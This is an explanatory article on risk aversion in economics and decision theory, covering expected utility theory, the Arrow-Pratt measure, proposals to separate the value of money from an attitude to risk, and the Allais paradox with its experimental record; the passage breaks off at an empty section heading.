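# Risk aversion: curved utility or a separate attitude to risk?

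## What is risk aversion, and how does expected utility theory describe it?

Risk aversion is the tendency to prefer a sure amount to a gamble that pays as much or more on average. A risk-averse person offered a choice between $50 for sure and an even chance of $0 or $100 takes the $50, although the gamble also pays $50 on average. Economists use risk aversion to explain why households insure their homes and investors spread their savings over many assets.

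The person could have either of two motives for this choice. The second $50 may be worth less to them than the first, so the chance of gaining it does not make up for the chance of going without the first. Or they may value every dollar equally but dislike the risk itself. Expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, describes both cases with a utility function whose graph flattens as the amount of money grows.

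### Lotteries, certainty equivalents and risk premiums

A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of possible outcomes, each with its probability. Owning a house that may burn down is a lottery in this sense, and so is a sure $50, which has only one outcome. The expected value of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a fair coin toss that pays either $100 or nothing, it is ½ × $0 + ½ × $100 = $50.

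The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as the lottery. De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016), in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, define the risk premium as the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. Someone who finds $40 exactly as good as the coin toss therefore has a risk premium of $10. An agent is risk averse if the premium is zero or positive for every lottery, risk neutral if it is always zero, and risk seeking if it is always zero or negative.

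Two lotteries can also differ in risk when neither is a sure thing. Suppose an agent flips two fair coins and wins $50 for each one that lands heads. The agent then gets $0 with probability ¼, $50 with probability ½ and $100 with probability ¼. A single coin flip for $100 has the same expected value, but it moves half of the probability on $50 down to $0 and half up to $100. This change is called a mean-preserving spread because it moves probability towards better and worse outcomes without changing the expected value. One could define risk aversion as a dislike of every such spread, instead of as a preference for getting a gamble's expected value for certain over taking the gamble. Within expected utility theory, the two definitions apply to the same agents, but outside it they may not.

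### From Bernoulli to von Neumann and Morgenstern

Expected value alone is a poor guide to choice, as mathematicians noticed early in the eighteenth century. *Risk and Choice* (Gollier, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) begins its history of the subject with the St. Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in a letter of 1713. A coin is tossed until it first lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ⁻¹ units of money if that happens on toss n. Each possible length of the game adds half a unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet nobody seems willing to pay more than a modest sum to play. In 1738 Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed what became the standard solution, in which each additional unit of money adds less value than the one before. According to Gollier and colleagues, a player with a logarithmic value function and an initial wealth of 10 units would pay at most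 2.88 units to play.

Bernoulli proposed his utility function without deriving it. More than two centuries later, the mathematician von Neumann and the economist Morgenstern derived a utility function from rules, or axioms, about preferences between lotteries in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Textbooks now state these axioms slightly differently. The version below follows the philosopher Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*.

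- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. An agent who violates this rule may pay for a series of trades that ends where it began.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
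- Independence: a preference between two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed in equal proportion with a third.
- Reduction: only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, not the number of stages by which chance arrives at them.

Many people think continuity is too strong, because they deny that any risk of death, however small, would be worth taking for £10. Stefánsson replies that the same people would presumably risk crossing a street to pick up a £10 note. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom, since it requires a definite preference even between lotteries that nobody will ever face.

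Expected utility theory depends most on the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $0 or $100. Now suppose that, whichever option the agent chooses, it has only a 10% chance of receiving that option and otherwise gets nothing. The choice is then between a 10% chance of $40 and a 5% chance of $100, and by independence the agent must still prefer the $40 option. The argument for this is that the choice makes no difference in the 90% of cases where the agent gets nothing, and in the other 10% the agent faces the original choice, which it has already settled. One objection is that the $40 appealed to the agent because it was certain, and in the second choice it no longer is. Many people make choices that violate the axiom.

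Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom explicitly, and that its absence caused great confusion until the economist Edmond Malinvaud resolved the matter in 1952. The original axioms concern abstract "utilities", so two equally good things count as the same item. Replacing one with the other in a mixture therefore changes nothing, which means independence was already implicit in the axioms.

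According to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks the lotteries. For a lottery with outcomes x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the expected utility is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

and the agent prefers whichever lottery has more of it. The link with independence is visible in the formula. If two lotteries give the same outcome the same probability, that outcome adds the same term to both sums, and the term cancels when one compares them. What an outcome contributes depends on its own utility and probability, and never on what else the agent might have got.

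### How choices fix the utility function

The proof of the theorem also provides a way to measure utility. The best outcome under consideration is assigned utility 1 and the worst 0. For any outcome B in between, there is a lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds exactly as good as B. The utility of B is the probability of the best outcome in that lottery. In Stefánsson's example, a person likes apples better than bananas and bananas better than citrus fruit. If she is indifferent between a banana and a lottery that gives an apple with probability 0.75 and a citrus fruit otherwise, then a banana has utility 0.75 on this scale.

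Von Neumann and Morgenstern give the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To find out which of the two differences in preference is larger, we can offer this person a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass that is equally likely to contain tea or milk. If they prefer the coffee, the difference between milk and coffee is larger than the difference between coffee and tea, at least in the theory's sense of "utility".

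The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary, because adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks lotteries. So u has no natural zero or unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this to an early stage of thermometry, when physicists had a temperature scale but no absolute zero or absolute unit. It is therefore meaningful to say that the step in utility from C to B is three times the step from B to A, but not that A has twice the utility of B. Any other change to u alters the ranking of some lotteries. For example, squaring √x gives x, which ranks sure amounts of money the same way but ranks lotteries differently.

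### The square-root agent

An imagined agent, the square-root agent, has the utility function u(x) = √x, where x is its total wealth in dollars. Suppose it owns nothing and faces the even chance of $0 or $100. Its expected utility is ½√0 + ½√100 = 5. A sure $25 has the same utility, because √25 = 5. The certainty equivalent is therefore $25, and the risk premium is $25, half of the $50 expected value. The agent would take a sure $50 over the gamble, since √50 is about 7.07, which is more than 5.

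An interviewer who didn't know that the agent's utility function was a square root could work it out from the agent's choices. For each sure amount, the table gives the probability of winning $100, rather than nothing, at which the agent is indifferent between the lottery and the sure amount.

| Sure amount | Probability of $100 that makes the lottery equally good |
|---|---|
| $1 | 0.1 |
| $25 | 0.5 |
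| $49 | 0.7 |
| $64 | 0.8 |
| $81 | 0.9 |

The first $25 raises the agent's utility halfway up the scale, and the other $75 raises it the rest of the way. The agent has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the graph of u is concave.

Splitting the risk helps such an agent. With two separate coin flips that each pay $50 or nothing, its expected utility is ¼ × 0 + ½ × 7.07 + ¼ × 10, or about 6.04, and the certainty equivalent rises from $25 to about $36.43. Bernoulli advised his readers to divide goods at risk into several portions.

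### Why concavity and risk aversion go together

A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. For the coin toss, the expected utility of 5 is the height of the line from (0, 0) to (100, 10) at its midpoint. The utility of a sure $50 is the height of the curve at $50, which is above the line.

Jensen's inequality extends this to lotteries with any number of outcomes. If u is concave and X is a lottery with expected value m, then

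E[u(X)] ≤ u(m).

This is because a concave curve never lies above its tangent. Using the tangent to u at m, we get u(x) ≤ u(m) + u′(m)(x − m) for every outcome x. The average of x − m is zero, so taking the expected value of both sides gives E[u(X)] ≤ u(m). The certainty equivalent is the sure amount whose utility equals E[u(X)]. Since more money always has more utility, the certainty equivalent cannot exceed m, so the risk premium is never negative.

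The converse is shorter. Suppose an expected utility maximiser never prefers a lottery to its expected value for sure. Then for any amounts x and y and any probability p,

u(px + (1 − p)y) ≥ pu(x) + (1 − p)u(y),

and this is just the definition of concavity. So within the theory an agent is risk averse if and only if its utility function is concave. A straight line gives risk neutrality, and a function that grows steeper gives risk seeking.

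### Measuring the degree of risk aversion

One might hope to read the strength of risk aversion off the second derivative u″, which measures how fast the slope changes. But doubling u doubles u″ and alters no choice. Dividing by the slope u′ removes the problem, and the result is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion at wealth w:

A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w).

The statistician Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, and independently the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced this measure, and it bears both their names. Its meaning comes from small gambles. Let an agent with wealth w face a gamble ε with expected value zero and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the expected value). The risk premium π satisfies u(w − π) = E[u(w + ε)]. The worked derivation in HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* approximates both sides. The left is close to u(w) − u′(w)π.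 On the right the term in u′ vanishes, because ε averages zero, and what remains is close to u(w) + ½u″(w)σ². Setting the two equal gives

π ≈ ½ · A(w) · σ².

For the square-root agent, A(w) = 1/(2w). If the agent has $10,000 and faces an even chance of gaining or losing $100, the variance is 10,000 and the formula gives a premium of 25 cents, within a thousandth of a cent of the exact figure. For large gambles, the formula can be far off. For the penniless agent's coin toss for $100, with w set at the expected value of $50, it gives a premium of $12.50, but the true premium is $25.

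The premium depends heavily on wealth. With $10,000 in the bank, the same agent would demand a premium of only about six cents on the $0-or-$100 toss. This is an example of a general result that Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, credit to Pratt. If A falls as wealth rises, the premium for a given lottery falls too. Pratt also showed that the local measure can be used to compare agents' risk aversion for gambles of any size. If one agent has a higher A than another at every level of wealth, its risk premium is at least as large for every lottery, and its utility function is a concave transformation of the other's.

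Two families of utility functions dominate applied work. The first has constant absolute risk aversion:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), with α > 0.

Here A(w) = α at every level of wealth. Initial wealth only multiplies the exponential term by a constant, so it does not affect choices between gambles. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the toss for $100 has a certainty equivalent of about $38 for both a pauper and a millionaire. Few economists believe this is literally true, and Arrow held that absolute risk aversion should fall as wealth rises, but exponential utility functions make calculations easy.

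The second family has constant relative risk aversion, where relative risk aversion is wealth times the absolute coefficient, w · A(w):

u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), with u(w) = ln w in the case γ = 1.

The coefficient equals γ at every level of wealth, so the premium stays a fixed share of wealth when the gamble grows in proportion to wealth. The square-root agent belongs to this family with γ = ½ (the factor of 2 in front of the root changes only the unit of utility). Facing an even chance of gaining or losing half its wealth, it would give up about 6.7% of its wealth to avoid the gamble, however rich it is. For Bernoulli's logarithm, with γ = 1, the share is about 13.4%.

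### One attitude or two?

All of these premiums come from the curvature of u. The square-root agent is neutral towards risk in utility, so it is indifferent between a lottery with an expected utility of 5 and a sure outcome with a utility of 5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw that this might leave something out, and asked whether a person could also attach a positive or negative value to the mere act of taking a chance. They concluded that nobody could formulate such a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction at the level of their axioms, because they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

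That shows what the theory can express, but not why someone takes the $50. O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018), in *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, argue that the basic intuition of risk aversion is not closely tied to expected utility and that other models also capture it. A concave u fits someone to whom the second $50 matters less than the first. It may also fit the choice of someone who values both equally but dislikes the toss. This leaves open whether a concave u describes one attitude or combines two.

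## Does a curved utility function show how much a good is worth or how risk is disliked?

Daniel Bernoulli thought his concave curve showed how much people gain from each further unit of money. Alaoui and Penta (2025) point out in *What's in a u?* that he called this gain *emolumentum*, Latin for benefit, rather than utility. On his reading, someone prefers a sure billion dollars to an even chance of two billion because the first billion buys things that matter far more to them than anything the second could buy.

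The economist David Friedman, in *Why Risk Aversion Isn't*, makes the standard case that the curve shows how much a good is worth. One job pays $60,000 a year, and another is equally likely to pay $20,000 or $100,000. Someone who takes the uncertain job loses the dollars between $20,000 and $60,000 if things go badly, and gains those between $60,000 and $100,000 if they go well. People buy the more important things first, so the dollars lost matter more than the dollars gained. This explanation does not refer to a dislike of uncertainty. Friedman concludes that risk aversion is a taste concerning money, which implies nothing about how the same person will gamble with other goods. He imagines a patient with fifteen years to live who can have an operation that is equally likely to extend this to thirty years or kill them. If the patient most wants to bring up children, and fifteen years is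 too short for that, they may choose the operation even though they would refuse the uncertain salary.

In 1952, Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage held instead that u represents only an agent's choices between lotteries, and this became the orthodox view among decision theorists. Friedman even suggested calling u a "choice-generating function" so that nobody would confuse it with the value of sure things. On this view, a concave u summarises which lotteries an agent accepts but doesn't explain why. Alaoui and Penta observe that economists don't always keep to this view. Economists have long assumed that a profit-maximising firm must be neutral towards risk because every dollar of profit counts the same for it. But if u represents only choices between lotteries, the firm's valuation of sure profits implies nothing about u.

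### Two attitudes in one curve

Critics of both readings hold that people have separate attitudes to a good and to risk, and that the theory fails to distinguish them. According to Stefánsson and Bradley's *What Is Risk Aversion?* (2019), the philosopher John Watkins insisted in 1977 that a person could value every dollar equally and still, because of their temperament, turn down bets that would make money on average. Expected utility theory can describe this person only with a concave u. If we read the curve as Bernoulli did, we would wrongly conclude that their tenth dollar matters less to them than their first.

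The philosopher Bengt Hansson (1988), in *Risk aversion as a problem of conjoint measurement*, gives an example of the opposite mistake. A gambler would like a copy of a new book, *Speculator's Almanack*. A decision analyst offers him either one copy for sure or an even chance of none or two, and he takes the one copy. He makes the same choice when the analyst raises the two copies to three. Since he has turned down an expected 1½ copies for a single one, the analyst tells him that he must be pretty risk averse. The gambler replies that he has a temperament for taking risks, but that a second or third copy is practically useless to him. In Stefánsson and Bradley's version, the gambler already owns a copy and refuses to swap it for an even chance of none or three. They add that the book might have great sentimental value but a low market price, so he couldn't sell the extra copies for what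 the first is worth to him.

Greg Davies, in *Rethinking Risk*, complains that economists have tried to use one function where two are needed. He argues that people become less sensitive to further gains even when no chance is involved. This falling sensitivity can't be an attitude to risk, although it affects which risks people take.

### Two replies

Some decision theorists doubt that people can tell the two attitudes apart. To find out how much you value the second $50, you may have to ask yourself which gambles you would accept, and then you have no independent measure of how much you dislike risk. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that Hansson's gambler doesn't need to measure either attitude precisely. He knows that a third copy of the book is nearly worthless to him, and this is enough to justify what he tells the analyst. Even if introspection failed completely, they argue, the falling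 worth of extra copies and the dislike of risk would still be different things. They seem right that the two differ. But the book is an extreme case, and most people would probably struggle to say how much of their reluctance to gamble for $100 comes from each source.

Other theorists, including the economist John Harsanyi, reply that expected utility theory doesn't need the distinction. On this formalist view, the theory represents choices mathematically, without explaining or guiding them. If a concave u reproduces the choices of both Watkins's bettor and Hansson's gambler, it doesn't matter that their reasons differ.

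Stefánsson and Bradley object that people usually want more from the theory. People want to say that someone chose an option because it had the highest expected utility for that person, but this explains little if the utilities only summarise the person's choices. An adviser who bases a policy on people's utilities must assume that these exist before and independently of the choice. A theory of how rational agents reason also has to distinguish between the reasons they might have. Economists use the theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices, as Stefánsson notes elsewhere, and the formalist reply defends at most its use for prediction.

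Stefánsson and Bradley concede to their opponents that, unless utility can be measured without assumptions about risk preferences, one can regard the claims of Watkins and Hansson as "literally meaningless". To solve this problem, they propose a theory in which people have desires about chances as well as outcomes. Several other authors have stayed within expected utility theory and divided u into two parts.

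### Strength of preference

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981 working paper, published in *Management Science* in 1982) describes a person who is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The lottery's expected value is four oranges, so the person has a risk premium of one orange and counts as risk averse. But if they value the first three oranges exactly as much as the next five, then three oranges are halfway in value between none and eight, which is also the lottery's average value to them. The declining value of additional oranges then explains the whole premium, and Dyer and Sarin call the person "relatively risk neutral".

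To make this precise, they use a second function, f, that measures strength of preference. The difference f(w) − f(x) is larger than f(y) − f(z) exactly when the person's preference for w over x is stronger than their preference for y over z. This is riskless value, or how strongly someone wants amounts of a good when no chance is involved. The utility function is then

u(x) = g(f(x)),

where g describes the person's attitude to risk in that value. If g is a straight line, all of the curvature in u comes from f. If g is concave, the person is relatively risk averse and demands a larger premium than the falling value of the good accounts for. (Economists also use the name "relative risk aversion" for the coefficient w · A(w), which is a different thing.)

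Comparing the certainty equivalent with the amount halfway in value shows a person's attitude to risk. For the person with the oranges, both are three. If the certainty equivalent were two oranges, the person would be averse to risk in value. If it were three and a half, they would like risk in value but still be risk averse in the usual sense, because three and a half is less than the expected four.

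Dyer and Sarin leave the shape of g open. In an unpublished 1979 manuscript that they discuss, David Bell and Howard Raiffa argued that a rational person should be equally averse to risk at every level of value. If so, g is either a straight line or an exponential function.

### The yardstick

Dyer and Sarin accept that strength of preference may ultimately rest on introspection. Alaoui and Penta instead define riskless value through choices. They argue that expected utility theory has always had room for both risk aversion and diminishing marginal utility. They want to refute a common view, expressed by the economist Menahem Yaari in 1987, that the two are "horses of different colors" and that the theory wrongly bonds them together.

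Alaoui and Penta imagine two observers who have seen an agent choose between money lotteries and agree that its utility function u is concave. One thinks the curve shows that each extra dollar is worth less to the agent, and the other thinks it shows a dislike of risk. Further choices between money lotteries won't settle the dispute, because u already summarises all of them. We have to compare a dollar with something else to say what it is worth, so Alaoui and Penta add a second good, the yardstick.

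The agent can trade the yardstick against money when no chance is involved. Write (m, y) for a bundle of m dollars and y units of the yardstick. To serve as a measure, the yardstick must satisfy a condition: adding the same amount of it to two bundles never changes which of them the agent prefers. The agent then ranks sure bundles by

f(m) + y,

where f(m) is the amount of the yardstick that it finds as good as m dollars. If f(m) = √m, the agent would exchange $25 for 5 units and $100 for 10 units.

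Alaoui and Penta now introduce lotteries over bundles and assume all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so the agent has a utility function u(m, y). It must rank sure bundles in the same order as f(m) + y, so it has the form g(f(m) + y) for some increasing function g. We can't learn the shape of g from choices between sure bundles, because any increasing function gives the same order.

To narrow down g, they add a condition called yardstick neutrality, under which the agent's preferences between money lotteries don't depend on how much of the yardstick it has. For example, if it prefers one gamble to another when it has no units of the yardstick, it still does when it has a hundred.

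It follows that g has constant absolute risk aversion. Giving the agent y more units shifts the argument of g by y. By neutrality, the shifted function ranks all money lotteries as the original did, and two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. So for every y there are numbers a > 0 and b such that

g(z + y) = a · g(z) + b for every value z.

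If g is smooth, differentiating once and then again gives g′(z + y) = a · g′(z) and g″(z + y) = a · g″(z). The factor a cancels in the ratio −g″/g′, so this ratio is the same at z + y as at z. Since y can be any amount, the ratio is a constant, α, and up to its zero and unit

g(z) = (1 − e^(−αz))/α, or g(z) = z if α = 0.

This is the exponential utility function, applied to value instead of dollars, and it has the form that Bell and Raiffa recommended. An agent with a positive α is averse to risk in value, and one with a negative α likes it. Bernoulli's reading of u is correct only if α = 0. The size of α depends on the unit in which we measure value. If we halved the unit, every f(m) would double and α would halve.

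To see how the two attitudes combine, let α_u and α_f be the coefficients of absolute risk aversion of u and f, that is, −u″/u′ and −f″/f′. Differentiating u(m) = g(f(m)) twice and dividing gives

α_u(m) = α · f′(m) + α_f(m).

The term α_f(m) is the risk aversion that would arise solely because each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. The other term adds the attitude to risk. It contains the factor f′(m) because a gamble over one dollar is a gamble over about f′(m) units of value.

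Dyer and Sarin had already derived this relation without assuming that α is constant. They used it to raise a difficulty for Bell and Raiffa that also affects Alaoui and Penta. Suppose that α_u and α_f are both constant and positive but not equal. Since f′ falls as the amount of money grows, α · f′ can equal the fixed difference between them only if α changes. An agent with a constant α therefore can't have this combination of attitudes. This restriction may not matter much, since few people's attitudes are likely to fit two exact exponential curves.

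### Same value of money, different attitude to risk

Consider an agent with f(m) = √m that owns nothing and faces the even chance of $0 or $100. In units of value, the lottery is an even chance of 0 or 10. If g is linear, the agent finds it as good as 5 units, or $25, just as the square-root agent does. If α = 0.1, the agent finds it as good as the value z for which

e^(−0.1z) = ½ · e⁰ + ½ · e^(−1) ≈ 0.684.

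This gives z ≈ 3.80, and since z = √m, the certainty equivalent is about $14.43. Both agents value money in the same way. Each would exchange $25 for 5 units of the yardstick, and for each, $25 is halfway in value between nothing and $100. The $10.57 difference between their certainty equivalents comes entirely from α. The table adds two agents with the same f who like risk.

| α | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
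|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $14.43 | $35.57 |
| 0 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| −0.1 | $38.45 | $11.55 |
| −0.2 | $51.39 | −$1.39 |

The agent with α = −0.1 resembles Hansson's gambler. It likes risk, yet it would take a sure $40 over the toss because the value it puts on each extra dollar falls so quickly. Only an agent with a stronger liking for risk, like the one in the last row, prefers the toss to its expected value. That agent would take the toss over any sure amount below $51.39.

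The balance between the two sources changes with wealth. For the agent with α = 0.1, the formula's terms for the falling worth of money and the attitude to risk are both 0.005 at a wealth of $100. At $10,000, they are 0.00005 and 0.0005, so the attitude to risk contributes ten times as much. Alaoui and Penta use the same idea to explain why even billionaires buy insurance.

In a profit-maximising firm, risk aversion can come only from the attitude to risk. The firm's yardstick is its own currency, so f(m) = m and α_f = 0, but α can still be positive. Alaoui and Penta give the example of a monopolist whose price is equally likely to be higher or lower than expected by some amount. A risk-neutral firm produces the same quantity however large this amount is, whereas a firm with positive α produces less as the amount grows, provided its marginal costs don't fall with output. Economists who infer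 risk neutrality from profit maximisation are therefore implicitly assuming that g is linear.

If α is an attitude to risk, it should be the same whatever is at stake. Dyer and Sarin conjectured this, and in Alaoui and Penta's theory it follows from applying g to the total value of everything the agent has. Alaoui and Penta imagine a Formula 1 driver who insures himself and diversifies his investments but takes great risks on the track. He is so rich that each further dollar is worth about the same to him, so his caution with money must come from a positive α. The same α applies when he races, so his boldness there must mean that each further success is worth more to him than the one before, by enough to outweigh his dislike of risk. David Friedman would explain the driving in much the same way, but he could explain the insurance only by supposing that each further dollar is still worth less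 to the driver than the one before.

### How much rests on yardstick neutrality?

Alaoui and Penta call yardstick neutrality natural and necessary. Without it, an agent's preferences between money lotteries would depend on a hidden variable, the amount of the yardstick, and a utility function for money alone would have no clear meaning. Yet an agent can satisfy all of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and violate neutrality. For example, an agent with u(m, y) = √(√m + y) values the toss for $100 at $6.25 with none of the yardstick and at about $24.41 with 100 units. It becomes less cautious as it has more value overall, much as Arrow expected people to do as they grow richer. Alaoui and Penta could answer that f already explains why the rich are bolder, because f′ falls. A changing α would then be unnecessary for this purpose, but that wouldn't make it unreasonable.

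The two attitudes can be separated without assuming neutrality. In *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion*, Yonatan Aumann (2016) considers several goods, or one good at several times, and assumes that preferences between sure amounts of some of them don't depend on the amounts of the others. Under suitable conditions, a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu then yields a value function for each good, and the agent ranks sure bundles by the sum of these values. Aumann defines risk aversion using only the agent's order of preference, and proves that an agent is risk averse in this sense exactly when u is concave relative to the sum. He expressly declines to assume that preferences between lotteries over one good are independent of the other goods, the kind of assumption neutrality makes, but his approach doesn't provide the single number α.

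One of his two definitions, which he takes from the economist Scott Richard, equates risk aversion with a preference for hedging. An agent with f(m) = √m can choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives it either $100 or 10 units of the yardstick, so the total value is always 10. The second gives it both or neither, so the total value is 20 or 0. An agent with a linear g is indifferent between the gambles, one with a concave g prefers the first, hedged gamble, and one with a convex g prefers the second.

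This weakens the formalist reply, which relied on the two attitudes leading to the same choices. The square-root agent's choices between money lotteries fit f(m) = √m with α = 0. They fit f(m) = ln(1 + √m) with α = −1 equally well, because g(z) = e^z − 1 then turns f back into √m. On the second description, $25 already has about three quarters of the value of $100, and the agent values the toss as highly as $25 only because it likes risk. No choice between money lotteries can tell us which description is correct. But an agent of the first kind is indifferent between the hedged and the unhedged gamble, and an agent of the second kind strictly prefers all or nothing. (A positive α is impossible here, because g would then have an upper limit and √m has none. By similar reasoning, Alaoui and Penta show that Bernoulli's logarithm, which has no limit in either direction, requires α = 0.)

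The function g may not describe an attitude to risk. It applies to each outcome separately, so a critic could say that it only makes extra value count for less when the agent already has a lot. The agent also maximises the expected value of a single function, and so obeys the independence axiom. No choice of f and g can therefore represent the attitude to risk of someone who takes a sure $20 over the toss for $100 but prefers a 5% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $20.

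## Which common choices can no utility function explain?

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais set out two problems to which many people give answers that no utility function can explain.

### Allais's hundred tickets

The first problem has prizes of $1 million and $5 million (Allais used 100 million and 500 million francs). In the version Stefánsson and Bradley give, somebody draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random, and the ticket determines the prize that each option pays.

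| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5m | $0 |

The agent chooses between A and B, and then separately between C and D. Many people choose A for the sure million and D for the larger prize.

For an expected utility maximiser, the first choice depends on the difference

EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.01·[u(1m) − u(0)] − 0.10·[u(5m) − u(1m)].

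Tickets 12 to 100 don't appear here, because they pay $1 million under both options and their terms cancel. Under C and D, the same tickets pay nothing, so their terms cancel again:

EU(C) − EU(D) = 0.01·[u(1m) − u(0)] − 0.10·[u(5m) − u(1m)].

The two differences are identical whatever the shape of u. If they are positive, the agent chooses A and C, and if they are negative, it chooses B and D. Only an agent that is indifferent in both choices could pick A and D.

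If changing the curvature of u changes one choice, it changes the other too. If the square-root agent has no other wealth, it compares 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 with 0.10 × 1,236 = 123.6, so it takes B and D. An agent with a constant relative risk aversion of 2 and $10,000 in the bank takes A and C. An agent with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would take the sure million only if it owned less than about ten cents, and it would then choose C as well.

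### The common-ratio problem

Allais's second problem scales down the chances of winning. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known version in 1979. People choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Many take the sure $3,000 in the first choice but the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

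The second choice is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter. Since the zero of u is arbitrary, we can set u(0) = 0. Someone who prefers the sure amount then has

u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000),

and multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25·u(3,000) > 0.20·u(4,000).

An expected utility maximiser who takes the sure $3,000 must therefore also prefer the 25% chance of $3,000. The square-root agent, again starting with no wealth, does both. The sure amount has a utility of 54.8, and the gamble has an expected utility of 50.6. Dividing the probabilities by four reduces these figures to 13.7 and 12.6.

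### Why the choices seem reasonable

In Allais's problem, choosing A over B lowers the chance of getting nothing from 1% to zero. Choosing C over D lowers it from 90% to 89%. In both cases, the agent gives up a 10% chance of getting $5 million instead of $1 million. Under expected utility theory, the two reductions are worth the same, but Stefánsson and Bradley note that most people care more about eliminating a small risk than about slightly reducing a large one.

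Stefánsson describes a common defence of the choices. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing when they could have had a million for certain. In the second choice, they may get nothing whichever option they take, so a slightly larger chance of getting nothing seems worth accepting for the bigger prize.

People may choose A because they are averse to receiving nothing, rather than because A is certain. Stecher (2020) and two co-authors report laboratory evidence of this aversion, and find little or no sign of a separate attraction to certainty. The aversion can't simply be a very low utility for $0, because u(0) enters both comparisons in the same way. It must be an objection to any option with some chance of paying nothing, which counts against only B in the first choice but against both options in the second.

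### How common is the pattern?

Kahneman and Tversky asked students about hypothetical prizes. In the common-ratio problem, 80% took the sure 3,000 in one choice and 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 in the other, according to Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. Kahneman and Tversky's version of Allais's own problem first offered 2,400 Israeli pounds for sure or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) reports that 82% took the sure amount in the first choice and 83% took the 33% chance of 2,500 in the second.

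Later experiments produced more varied results. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) re-analysed 81 experiments on Allais's first problem, covering pairs of choices from about 9,000 participants. The pattern A and D clearly outnumbered the reverse, B and C, in 38 of the experiments (46.9%). Neither pattern dominated in 27, and the reverse dominated in 16. For the common-ratio problem, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) found the standard pattern in 85 of 143 designs (59.4%), no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15.

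Two of the studies that Blavatskyy and colleagues re-analysed tried several versions of Allais's problem. These were John Conlisk's 1989 study and Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller's 2012 study of Dutch students and a representative sample of the Dutch public. Participants not shown in the table made choices that fit expected utility theory.

| Experiment | Prizes | Participants | A and D | B and C |
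|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, standard wording | hypothetical millions | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, lotteries in stages | hypothetical millions | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Conlisk, pilot | small and real | 49 | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Huck and Müller, public | hypothetical millions | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, public | small and hypothetical | 501 | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| Huck and Müller, public | small and real | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
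| Huck and Müller, students | hypothetical millions | 70 | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Huck and Müller, students | small and hypothetical | 79 | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Huck and Müller, students | small and real | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% |

In Conlisk's study, far fewer people chose A and D when he presented each lottery as a series of stages instead of a single list of probabilities. In Huck and Müller's study, the size of the prizes affected choices more than whether the money was real. For the small prizes, which went up to about $28, the results were similar with real and imaginary money.

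The effect of larger real prizes is less clear. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that larger prizes make the pattern more common in Allais's problem but less common in the common-ratio problem. The common-ratio estimate is not statistically significant once they allow for similarities between experiments in the same country.

Allais's numbers also make his pattern more likely. Moving from A to B takes 11 percentage points of probability away from $1 million and puts ten of them on $5 million and one on nothing. In the second choice, an 11% chance and a 10% chance look much the same, which makes the larger prize more attractive. When experimenters split the probability about evenly between the top prize and nothing, the reverse pattern tends to be more common. In one such design, 56.2% of 155 participants chose B and C, and only 3.2% chose A and D. These results make it hard to treat the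 Allais pattern as a general law of how people respond to risk. They don't support expected utility theory, however, because choosing B and C also violates the independence axiom.

### Preference or noise?

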